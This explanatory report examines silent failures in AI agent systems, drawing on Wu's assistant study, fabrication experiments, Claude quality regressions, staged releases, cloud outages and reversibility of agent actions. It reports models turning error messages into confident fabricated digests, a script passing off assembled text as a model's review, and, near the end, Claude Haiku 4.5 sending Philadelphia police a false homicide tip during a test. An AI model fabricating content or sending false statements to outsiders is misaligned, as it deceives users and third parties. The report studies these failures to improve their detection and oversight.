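In the experiments with broken tools, the researchers planted the faults, so they knew where to look. When an agent is in daily use, somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, has run a personal assistant built on language models since March 2026, and published a study of its failures that June. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and used models from eight providers. Wu had set up 4,286 unit tests and 827 "governance checks", which compare the system with written rules, but they missed 22 silent failures in eight weeks.

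*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up from October, defines a silent failure as one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. A failure that triggers an alert is therefore still silent if the alert is too vague to act on.

### Five mechanisms

The June study sorts the incidents by what kept them hidden:

| Class | What kept the failure hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|
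| A, platform quirks | The machine behaved differently from what the programmer expected | A watchdog, which checks on other programs, stopped and stayed down for 7 days |
| B, wrong assumptions | One part of the system expected something that another part did not deliver | A model left out a line, so every later field moved up one place and users saw a separator as a title |
| C, lost errors | The system reported an error, but the cause disappeared on the way | An alert gave only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" for two days, when a free quota had run out |
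| D, fabrication | A model or script turned an error into believable content | Error messages became a news analysis |
| E, omissions and blind spots | Someone skipped an operating step, or a diagnostic tool failed too | A finished daily analysis never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Class E was the largest, with eight incidents, and Class D had four. The boundaries between classes are loose. For example, the watchdog stopped because of a platform quirk, but it stayed down for a week because nothing was checking it.

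Other developers have run into failures with the same mechanisms. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a timer for live shows that ran on a server without time-zone data. Every 60 seconds, the timer checked each show, failed to read its time zone and skipped it without logging an error.

### The "Hugging Face platform crisis"

Each night, one of the assistant's jobs looked for themes across about 290 saved notes. Models first extracted "signals" from the notes, and another model call then combined the signals into a digest. One night it went wrong like this:

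1. A note copied from the web contained a malformed character. The program crashed while writing its request to the model and sent only part of it.
2. The receiving program rejected the fragment with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed this message to the channel that the next program read as the model's answer. The error text was then stored as if it were a signal.
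4. The last model, asked to find a theme, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) The assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest.

Sending diagnostic messages to a separate error channel would have broken the chain, and this took a single change to the logging code. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" because the user receives a finished report instead of an error.

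In another Class D incident, a system alert ended up in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In another, an evening digest announced a software release that had never happened. In the fourth case, the model call for a weekly review failed, and an ordinary script assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review and recorded that a model had written it.

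Agents are prone to this because a tool's failure reaches the model only as more text in its history, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how much the labelling of that text matters. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, call tools that never returned usable data. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or invented a reason for refusing. When the model was told to base its answers on the tool's output, 14.1% of 688 answers were dishonest. The rate was 0% when the tool's status was "error" and 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the value had been blacked out.

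Wu's nightly job resembled the second condition, since the error text arrived where signals should have been. The words "HTTP Error" were still a clue, but the model had no instruction to treat them as a failure. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to state first whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. In a different experiment, checking the answer afterwards helped less. Kaynar and colleagues had software compare the values in an agent's answer with its tools' output while a second model looked for mistakes, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs.

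### The control file that muted every reply

Wu's assistant is built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. By default, OpenClaw prompts the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. In the version Wu used, the model replied with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing did. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software drops any message that contains only this acknowledgement, which spares the user dozens of empty messages a day.

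The agent accidentally applied this rule to the whole conversation:

1. After handling an alert, it wrote "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, apparently treating the file as scratch paper.
2. OpenClaw reserved that file for its regular checks. Once the file had content, OpenClaw told the model to send the acknowledgement if nothing needed attention.
3. The model then answered each of the user's messages with the acknowledgement.
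4. The delivery program removed the acknowledgement, which left nothing to send.

The user got no replies for 13 hours, even though every program worked as designed. Wu's remedy was to block the agent's file tools from writing to files with special meanings. OpenClaw now keeps the checklist in a database, where the agent can still replace it but is less likely to do so by accident.

A missing reply is fairly close to what J3016 calls an evident failure, because a person who has asked a question notices when no answer comes. The failure of the daily analysis to run was harder to notice, because nobody was waiting for it at a particular moment.

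### The backup and the blocked diagnostic tools

In the longest incident, which lasted 60 days, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system refused access. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helps run the system, tried six explanations, including the drive's format, the ownership of its files and a loose connection. The data contradicted all six. They repaired a real ownership problem, but the backups kept failing.

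The cause was a macOS privacy rule, which by default denies full disk access to programs started by a scheduler called cron. The same rule blocked the diagnostic tools when they tried to list open files, permissions and disk snapshots. The tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as "normal/empty". Wu and Claude found the cause only when they read the macOS log, which listed the refusals. The tools now save error messages separately and label a blocked request as blocked.

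Only part of the 60 days was discovery latency. The study also calls the period a 60-day investigation, and testing the six explanations took several weeks, so somebody knew for much of that time that the backup was failing but didn't know why. The user had no working backup either way, but the incident shows slow diagnosis at least as much as slow detection.

### Who noticed

The 22 incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and typically for several days. Faults in the code usually showed up the next time it ran. The failures that stayed hidden for a long time came from schedules, operating-system rules and monitoring programs, which the tests did not cover.

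According to Wu, a user discovered roughly 70% of the failures, for example because a digest "looked shallow" or had not arrived. Unit tests found approximately none. The 70% is an estimate for which the June study gives no count. If it refers to the 22 incidents, users found about 15 of them. The selection of incidents explains the result for unit tests, because a fault that a test caught in time never became a silent failure.

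In the follow-up, Wu judged that 16 of 24 incidents (the original 22 and two later ones) left nothing wrong in the assistant's messages for an automated reader to find. Such a reader could fully detect three of the others and partly detect five. A person could still discover many of the 16 by noticing that a message had not arrived. A program that checks only the text of delivered messages would need a list of expected messages to do the same.

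Anthropic had a similar experience on a much larger scale. On 26 March 2026 it changed Claude Code to make the agent drop its old reasoning once after an hour idle. A bug made it drop the reasoning at every later turn, and users complained that it had become forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by its own staff. The company fixed the bug on 10 April and says users' reports made this possible.

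*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people rather than automatic monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. These figures include crashes and other obvious failures, so they should be lower than Wu's. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. But it was often users who reported wrong model output, which monitors built for other services are poorly suited to detect.

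### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

The June study breaks nearly every incident down into three layers of cause. A trigger starts the trouble, an amplifier is a design flaw that spreads it, and a concealer keeps people from seeing it. The three incidents above divide up roughly as follows:

| Incident | Trigger | Amplifier | Concealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Platform crisis" | A malformed character | Error messages entered the channel for data | A model wrote them up as news |
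| Muted replies | The agent's note in a reserved file | The file changed how the model answered every message | The delivery program deleted the acknowledgements |
| Failed backup | macOS refused access to the drive | The same rule applied to everything the scheduler started | Blocked tools reported nothing unusual |

The scheme helps in choosing what to repair. Removing the malformed character would have fixed one digest, but separating errors from data also protects the job from the many other malformed characters on the web. In one case, the operators fixed a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automatic tool introduced the same omission in eight other scripts. They have since turned many such lessons into rules that programs check across the whole code base. None of these rules had been broken again by the end of the study, although some were only weeks old.

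### Breaking the system on purpose

An alarm may be silent because nothing is wrong or because it is broken. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant's delivery program, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours setting blocked the alerts, another program wrote warnings to a log without sending them, and a restart script reported success without checking. Anyone who relies on an agent to ask them to intervene has to know that its requests would reach them.

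Wu's method is to sabotage the system. Whoever adds a check must introduce the fault it is meant to catch, see the alarm go off, and then undo the fault. This resembles mutation testing, but it tests the alarms of a running system. Once, the operators planted a fault and no alarm went off. They found that the instructions for 67 governance checks were in a field that the checking program did not read. For months, the program had run 67 empty instructions and reported that all of them passed.

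A unit test can miss this kind of failure. Wu later found an alert that was supposed to fire when no language model was available, but it searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program never wrote. The alert's unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase. Only a test that made the models unavailable would have shown that the alert did not work.

Sabotage proves that an alarm responds to a fault someone has thought of. In a larger exercise, the operators attacked the system in 16 ways, ten of them copied from past incidents. The defences caught all 16, but only after the other six attacks had exposed gaps and the operators had filled them.

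### An audit that looks backwards

Partway through the study, the operators reviewed the first 15 incidents. They asked whether the checks in place before each incident could have caught it, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop a repeat:

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Would the earlier checks have prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
| Would they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
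| Was the cause a kind of problem that no check had considered? | 12 of 15 |
| Would the later checks block a repeat? | 13 of 15 |

The list included only failures that the checks had not prevented, so the review was almost bound to find zero. It cannot show what share of all faults the checks prevent. The count of 13 is a judgement by the people who wrote the new checks, and may include cases with only partial protection. The third row is more informative because it suggests that running the old checks more carefully would seldom have helped.

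In a follow-up test of the same idea on new material, Wu built a program that scans the assistant's messages for signs of fabrication, such as error codes in a news digest. Its fixed rules caught all six examples based on past incidents and raised no false alarms on four sound reports, but they missed all four new kinds of fabrication, including an invented conference acceptance. A language model checks a message only after a rule has flagged it, so the model would not have checked those four.

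Wu wrote down the rules for judging the reader before looking at the results. The reader flagged nothing in the first 12 days that it could raise alerts. Wu reports its precision as undefined because 100% would count the absence of alerts as a success. It had still flagged nothing by 5 October, after 56 more daily records. In August, however, Wu had noticed a nightly report that contained an invented credibility rating and wrongly moved a social-media source to a more reliable category. The reader had no rule for either mistake until Wu added one that day.

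The reader also had ten silent failures of its own during development. In one, it checked only the first 2,000 characters of an intact report and flagged the report as cut off. None of the ten was discovered through the reader's ordinary operation alone. This agrees with *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which found that in every observed case, the failing component reported that it was working.

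### What one system can establish

Wu studied one assistant on one computer, with one human operator who may be unusually attentive. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent coders, and Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Both had an interest in a tidy account, and a person and a model who work together can share a mistaken explanation. The shares of each class and the 70% are therefore weak evidence about other agents. Even the counts can be wrong. The first draft of the follow-up listed eight of the reader's ten failures, and the other two were found by comparing the draft with the project's change log.

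Like the records of Linux bugs, the list also leaves out whatever nobody had found yet. *FailureAtlas* (2026) adds that incident records in general under-represent silent failures, because most organisations have no means of noticing them. The size of the effect depends on how long failures last. If they arise evenly over a study of T days and take L days on average to find, with a constant chance of discovery each day, then:

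share found by the end = 1 − (L ÷ T) × (1 − e^(−T ÷ L))

Over 56 days, such a study would include about 95% of the failures that take 3 days on average to find, but only about 17% of those that take 150 days. So the latencies in the June study are probably shorter than those of the assistant's failures overall.

In September, Wu found one of the missing failures. Two jobs had been saving empty notes for about five months, so they were probably doing so during the June study. The program that stored the notes misread its instructions, threw away the content and reported success. It saved 327 empty notes, which the weekly review and the nightly digest then used. Wu found them by accident, when a count that should have been positive was zero.

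The causal chains are better supported than the percentages. Wu has published the code and the incident reports, so others can check that an error message could enter the data channel or that 67 checks were empty. One well-documented case is enough to show that a system can pass thousands of tests and still give its user a false report. The experiments by Sethi and colleagues and the bug in Claude Code also make it unlikely that only Wu's assistant fails this way.

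### Gray failure in cloud systems

Cloud engineers described a similar problem before language models were in wide use. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They define a gray failure as one that at least one user of a system can observe while the system's own monitoring considers it healthy. A "user" here can be a person or another program:

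| | The user sees no problem | The user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring sees no problem** | Normal operation, or a latent fault | Gray failure |
| **Monitoring sees a problem** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Open failure |

In one Azure incident, a virtual machine lost its network connection, but the monitoring program still received its "heartbeat" signals because they travelled by another route through the host computer. No one repaired the fault until a user complained. The assistant's 13 hours of muted replies belong in the same cell of the table, because its programs appeared healthy and only the user could see that no replies arrived.

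The "platform crisis" fits this definition less well. A user who believes the report sees no problem and the monitoring detects none, so the system counts as operating normally until someone doubts the report. In an ordinary gray failure, the user's complaint reveals what the monitoring misses, but a plausible fabrication prevents that complaint, at least for a while.

Gray failures also tend to get worse. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course in which a minor fault, such as a program gradually using up a computer's memory, begins to affect users and finally brings the system down, when monitoring detects it. The job that saved empty notes, by contrast, could have continued indefinitely, because storing them never got harder.

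The evidence from cloud systems has similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they rely on their experience at Azure and give no count. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018), a study of hardware that keeps running but far too slowly, collected 101 reports from engineers who still remembered the incidents. These sources are better evidence for the mechanism than for how common it is.

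For cloud services, Huang and colleagues recommend measuring what users experience, for instance by sending test messages between servers, and combining observations from many machines. Wu's automatic reader follows the first recommendation. The second is harder for a personal assistant like Wu's, which has only one user to notice that a report is wrong. When thousands of Azure customers lose access to their disks, by contrast, engineers can map the complaints and find the faulty switch.

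## Staged releases and faults that wait for a trigger

A company with many users can release a new version of its software to a few of them first and watch what happens before everyone else depends on it. This provides substitute feedback from real use and can reveal faults that no tester thought of. To catch a fault, though, the trial has to last longer than the fault's discovery latency, which includes any time the fault spends waiting for a trigger.

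### Canary and control

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary release as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. A small share of requests goes to the new version (the canary) and the rest go to the old one (the control). Both run at the same time because people use software differently at weekends, and that difference could look like a fault in a before-and-after comparison.

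If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the failure rate for the whole service rises by just one percentage point, which is easy to overlook. The monitoring program therefore has to count failures separately for the old and new versions.

Google recommends comparing no more than perhaps a dozen measures, chosen for how well they indicate problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. With too many measures, false alarms become common and operators start to ignore them. If the canary does much worse than the control, software can perform an automatic rollback, which stops the release and restores the old version, or call an engineer to decide.

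If the canary shows no problems, a gradual rollout continues in larger steps. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a first stage of a few hours to a day, followed by stages at 10%, 50% and 100% of users. The first stage is large enough to detect a fivefold increase in crashes but too small to detect subtle effects. Teams that release 20 times a day have to use much shorter trials.

Developers can also install new code everywhere but leave it switched off with a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on for chosen users or regions. They can turn the feature off again without a new release.

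In shadow mode, the new version receives real inputs while the old one does the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this passive because the new system only logs what it would have done. Its mistakes harm nobody, so nobody can complain about them, and the developers have to find them by comparing the two sets of outputs.

### How many requests a trial needs

If a fault has probability p of affecting any one request, the chance that it appears at least once in a trial of n canary requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same equation gives the chance of an error in a chain of spreadsheet formulas.

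A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 canary requests. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests. If the canary gets 1% of the traffic, the whole service has to handle 3 million requests for the canary to receive that many. A service with a million requests a day reaches that total in three days, while an office whose agent handles 1,000 requests a day would need more than eight years.

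One failure is also unlikely to attract attention if some requests fail anyway. With a normal failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 requests produce about ten failures, and an eleventh looks like chance. A fault that adds one failure per 10,000 requests raises the rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. The canary would have to handle about 900,000 requests before that difference reached three standard deviations (90 extra failures, against a standard deviation of 30).

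The formula treats every request as a fresh chance for the fault to appear, but requests made on the same day share a date, and often the same settings and stored data. A one-day canary on the 10th will miss a fault that appears only at the end of the month, however many requests it handles, because p is zero when the trigger doesn't occur during the trial. To find such a fault, testers have to run the trial long enough for the trigger to occur or supply the trigger deliberately, for example by setting a program's clock to 29 February.

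### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google's cloud services failed worldwide on 12 June 2025 because of code that had passed a gradual rollout two weeks earlier. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. (Ventrata was a customer whose online checkout had problems during the outage.) The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. It developed like this:

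1. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released them region by region. The faulty part of the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change arrived during the rollout, so the code looked healthy in every region.
2. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply globally, so the database copied the policy to all regions within seconds.
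3. Service Control read the blank fields in each region. The new code had no error handling for a missing value, so the program crashed, and it kept crashing each time it restarted.

The error was latent for 14 days but evident almost immediately once triggered. Engineers were working on the outage within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The developers had included a "red button" to switch off the new policy checks, which engineers had ready after about 25 minutes and finished rolling out within 40. Recovery in one large region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded the database they all depended on.

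The outage also disabled some of the alarms. Google's status page ran on the affected infrastructure, so the first public notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and received no signal of the outage.

Google first froze changes to Service Control, then promised longer-term fixes. It would copy global data in stages, with time between stages to detect problems, and put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. Google would also make Service Control "fail open", so that a broken check lets requests through rather than blocking them, and keep its own monitoring and communications running during an outage.

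According to Google, engineers would have caught the problem in staging if the feature had been behind a flag. That seems to assume that a policy with blank fields, or something similar, would have turned up there. If it hadn't, engineers might have switched the feature on everywhere by 12 June, with the same result. Copying the data in steps is a more direct remedy, because even an unforeseen trigger would then reach one region before the others.

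In a smaller outage in February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models also caused problems only for certain requests (Google Cloud, 2026). Automatic monitoring raised an alert after 17 minutes. Engineers rolled back the change, and full service returned 1 hour and 58 minutes after the outage began.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft figures reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024).

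CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But the update of 19 July was a data file with rules for detecting attacks, and the company did not stage such files. Sending it first to a canary group of 1% of machines would have limited the damage to roughly 85,000 machines. The company would hardly have needed statistics to detect the fault, since a large share of the canary machines would have crashed and stopped reporting.

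CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying fault to a program version from February, five months before the update. That version introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The tests and the first four rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules in the July update required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed.

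So CrowdStrike's staged release of the code also missed the fault, which stayed latent for 142 days. Google and CrowdStrike both treated code as dangerous and data as routine, although the data determined which parts of the code ran. CrowdStrike now sends rule updates to a canary group first and then to progressively larger groups, waiting after each step.

Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Ten days later, on 29 July, the number of Windows machines online was about 99% of usual.

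### When the backup version has the same fault

An automatic rollback needs a good version to return to. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes an outage on 29 October 2025 in which Microsoft's system had saved the faulty version as the good one. The Azure Front Door service directs web traffic to customers' sites. When customers changed their settings, each change passed through several stages, with a health check at each stage, and usually reached all locations within 5 to 10 minutes.

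On 29 October, an incompatible configuration passed every check. Each server loaded it and reported success, and the crash came later, when the servers cleared away the old configuration. By then the new configuration had spread worldwide, and the system had recorded it as the "last known good" version, which a rollback would restore.

Microsoft now makes servers finish all the processing before they report success, so a bad configuration should show up within ten seconds at each stage. It also added stages and lengthened the waits between them. As a result, a change took about 45 minutes to reach every location instead of 5 to 10, which is a problem for a customer who wants to block an attack.

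### Declines in Claude's quality

A language model's poor answers are harder to count than crashes, because each request still succeeds and a single poor answer could be bad luck. Anthropic has published two accounts of declines in answer quality. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and the account of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 includes two changes besides the bug that made the agent forgetful.

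| Fault or change | Began | How it came to light | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Complaints from early August; investigation from late August | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in answers | 25 August 2025 | The same investigation | 2 September |
| Likeliest next word sometimes dropped | 25–26 August 2025 | The same investigation, then complaints about a second model | 4 and 12 September |
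| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon afterwards | 7 April |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | Complaints; over a week to find and confirm the cause | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | Broader tests during the investigation | 20 April |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. To see why the early complaints were so hard to interpret, suppose users dislike 10% of normal answers and 30% of those from the wrong servers (both rates are invented). At 0.8%, the overall share of disliked answers rises from 10% to 10.16%, and it takes about 316,000 ratings for that increase to equal three standard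 deviations. At 16%, the share rises to 13.2%, and about 800 ratings are enough.

The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average didn't show. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, later ones from the same user were likely to go there too, so users had good reason to disagree about whether Claude had become much worse.

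The third fault was a bug in the compiler, the program that prepares the model's code for Google's TPU chips. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide the bug. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the bug, which gave completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and request batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

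Rolling back one model did not always fix the others. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a notice that an update had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that Anthropic then reversed it. The dates match those of the second fault in the table, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

Anthropic used canary groups, benchmarks and spot checks, but its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

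The 2026 changes still got past Anthropic's checks. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm in the instruction to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The reduction in reasoning on 4 March was different, because Anthropic knew that quality would fall slightly and accepted this in return for faster answers. Complaints about that change revealed a bad decision rather than an unknown error.

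Users helped greatly to find these problems, and they were also harmed by the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. A user sees only one version at a time and can't tell whether the model has got worse or the task is harder. Only the company can compare complaints about the new version with complaints about the old one, and it can do so only if it records which version and server produced each answer.

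Both accounts come from the company responsible for the faults, and neither gives the number of complaints in a period when nothing was wrong, so readers cannot calculate how much a given rise should have worried the engineers. For any change that might reduce the quality of Claude's work, Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

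### Canary releases of agents

The Brazilian bank Nubank has published unusually detailed results from staged releases of agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five customer-support agents, including one that tracks the delivery of new cards and can order replacements. The bank tests each version on recorded or simulated conversations, then gives it 1% to 5% of real conversations and watches customer satisfaction, the error rate, and how many customers need a human. Ten versions of the card agent started at 1%. Satisfaction with the best ones was 37 percentage points higher than with the original agent.

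These measures work well for detecting unhelpful agents, but much less well for detecting agents that give wrong answers. Nubank asks about satisfaction right after the conversation, so a customer who is told politely and confidently that the card will arrive on Tuesday may give a high score and discover the mistake on Wednesday. The bank's evaluations before release cover part of this gap by checking whether the agent looked up the delivery data.

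A canary release limits the damage from faults discovered this late, if it lasts long enough. Suppose an agent sends 20,000 messages a day, a new version gets 5% of them wrong, and the first complaints arrive after three days. By then, an immediate full release has produced 3,000 wrong messages, while a canary release handling 1% of messages has produced 30. But if the canary ends after one day and everyone gets the new version, the total by the third day is 2,010.

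*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that when an agent revises its own instructions or tools, each revision pass an audit and then a canary stage before it becomes permanent. The proposal bars the agent from changing itself during the canary stage, because the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the audit. It also requires a stop condition and a named authority to stop the trial. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers for automatic rollback, such as leaked data or an unusual mix of tool calls. Monitoring the mix of tool calls could catch an agent that suddenly issues many refunds, but not one that issues the usual number to the wrong customers.

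### Agents in shadow mode

A canary may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. For one that changes records or starts other processes, the same proposal for self-revising agents recommends shadow mode or human approval of each action instead. For high-risk medical and research software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations first record a model's outputs without acting on them, then move to limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. Both sources offer recommendations without measurements of how many errors shadow mode catches.

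If an agent prepares bookkeeping entries in shadow mode while an accountant does the real work, their entries can be compared on the same day. The agent might record a $1,200 subscription expense for January where the accountant records $100. The agent's entry would pass every check on the ledger, but the comparison would expose the error. It would miss the error if the accountant made the same mistake, and someone has to review the differences, many of which will be harmless.

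Shadow mode works less well for long tasks, because an agent's later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones. Suppose the agent decides to email a supplier for a missing invoice. In shadow mode it sends nothing and gets no reply, so the developers can judge its decision to ask but not what it would have done with the answer. They could invent a reply, but they would then be testing the agent's later steps in a simulation.

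Running two versions side by side can also cause problems. Google warns that they may influence each other through shared storage, and that artificial test traffic on a billing system could charge real customers. A shadow agent therefore needs tools that can read the real data but cannot write to it, send anything or spend money.

### Actions that no rollback can reverse

Restoring an old version of an agent, like halting it, leaves its earlier actions in place. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into reversible ones, compensable ones, whose effects someone can make acceptable by a further action, and irreversible ones. Repeating an action is a separate risk, which arises when a trial replays old requests or an agent restarts halfway through a task:

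| Action | If the agent repeats it | If someone tries to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Usually harmless | Nothing to reverse |
| Editing a private file | May apply the change twice | A saved copy restores it, if nobody has edited the file since |
| Booking a ticket | May book a second seat | Cancellation, perhaps for a fee |
| Paying a supplier | May pay twice | A refund, if the supplier cooperates |
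| Sending an email | Sends a second copy | Only a correction |

Good tool design removes much of the danger of repeated calls. Nubank makes its action tools idempotent, so calling one twice has the same effect as calling it once. If an agent requests a replacement card, gets no clear answer and tries again, the customer still receives only one card. Idempotence does not prevent the agent from ordering a card it should not have ordered.

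Undoing a change is harder. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the agent or its operator must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. A sent message fails the third condition even if the sender can delete it, because its readers still know what it said.

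They also tested what happens when a person edits a file after an agent does. Restoring the agent's starting copy brought back the original text but erased the person's later work. A program that merged the versions kept both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The same problem occurred in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created made the database look as it had before but also removed a row someone had added since.

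Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. They classed 333 as only reading information and put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six, so the draft may make the tools look more reversible than they are.

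For actions that can't be exactly reversed, engineers borrow the "saga" pattern from databases, which pairs each step of a long process with a compensating step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls for specifying the compensating step before the agent may act, but notes that some actions have none. Compensation also gets difficult when several agents have changed the same data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It also recommends keeping provenance records for external actions such as payments and messages.

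Many compensating steps have a deadline. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services include in each response to an agent whether the action can be undone and until when. Some services would allow a reversal only within a time limit, and others would reverse the action but keep the payment. An operator could then compare the deadline with how long errors take to surface. If a hotel allows free cancellation for 24 hours and customers usually report wrong bookings after three days, the cancellation right is of little use, so someone has to check bookings on the day the agent makes them. An email has no cancellation period, so any check has to come before the agent sends it.

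## A false police tip reported two months later

When an agent writes to a stranger, the person running it may not know there is a message to correct. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody at the company noticed until late September.

### What the model sent

In an automated test, the model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026),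 which quotes Anthropic's report at length.

The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and added that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The website gave no description of the killer. The model asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
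|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 pm | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to detect it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also dates the notification to 7 October, but Anthropic gives 8 October in a note in its report and says it had just finished its technical review.

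Anthropic believes the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view. This is plausible, because the same text would have been harmless on a practice page. The explanation makes little difference to the police, who objected that an AI system had presented fabricated information as if it came from someone with information about a homicide.

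### Who could have noticed

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam label kept a detective from wasting time on the tip, but it also meant that the person most likely to complain never saw it. Even a suspicious detective could not have traced the tip to Anthropic from the form, because the contact fields were empty and a person could easily have written the text.

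To Anthropic, the run would have looked like a success, because the model had chosen an example task, filled in the form and submitted it. Someone could recognise the error only by reading what the model wrote and realising that the website was real and the statement was false.

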